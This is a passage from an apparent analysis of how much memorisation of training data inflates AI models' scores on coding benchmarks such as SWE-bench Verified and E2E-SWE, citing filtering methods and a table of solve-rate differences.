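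OpenAI argues that exposure raises current models' scores too, because some tests in SWE-bench Verified require details that aren't in the issue. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another requires a parameter called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2 solved that issue, and its reasoning included the fact that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1. Memory could plausibly help in this way, although the model could have learned the name from Django's release notes without seeing the fix.

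OpenAI doesn't measure how much exposure adds to a score, but its review of the tests allows a rough check. Its reviewers examined 138 issues that o3 often failed and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%), which they judged extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Claude Fable 5 failed about 25 issues on average, so it must have solved at least 57 of the 82. Either the reviewers were too pessimistic, or the model filled in the missing details by guessing conventional names or recalling the real ones.

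Anthropic has tried to remove the effect of recall by discarding problems whose solutions a model may have memorised. For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, it had a Claude model estimate the probability that each patch came from memory, giving little weight to similarities that any competent programmer would produce. It then removed every problem for which any compared model's patch had an estimated probability of at least 0.7, which was 8% to 15% of the problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. This suggests that recall explains little of the difference between the two models, though it could still have raised both scores.

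*E2E-SWE* compares solve rates directly. For each model, the table shows how much more often it solved the tasks on which its containment exceeded 50% than its other tasks. The margins of error are approximate and assume that tasks are independent.

| Model | Tasks above 50% | Difference in solve rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 | −0.6 points | ±19 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | +9.6 points | ±20 points |
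| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | +5.3 points | ±21 points |

None of these differences is distinguishable from zero. The margins of error are wide enough to include a large benefit, but they rule out one as large as the 37-point gap for StarCoderBase, at least as a simple difference between the two groups of tasks. A smaller effect is plausible because a model can solve an MBPP problem by remembering a few lines, whereas a whole repository fails if a single behaviour is missing. The Claude models also solve many of the other tasks without much overlap, so memory can add less to their scores.

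Fable 5's nearly equal solve rates could still hide a benefit from recall if the tasks with high containment are harder. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol solved 45% of the 30 tasks on which Fable 5 had high containment and 64% of the others. This would suggest that recall had made up for a difference of about 19 points in Fable 5's results. If GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well on both groups, recall would appear to have added almost nothing. Comparing the two models this way would require only the task-by-task results that the benchmark already produces.

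If the 9.6-point benefit on 25 tasks is real, it would raise Claude Opus 5's overall score by only 1.3 points, because those tasks make up 13% of the benchmark. At the upper end of the margin of error, the increase would be about 4 points. Containment can't detect when a model remembers a project's design but implements it with different code, so neither figure includes any benefit from that.
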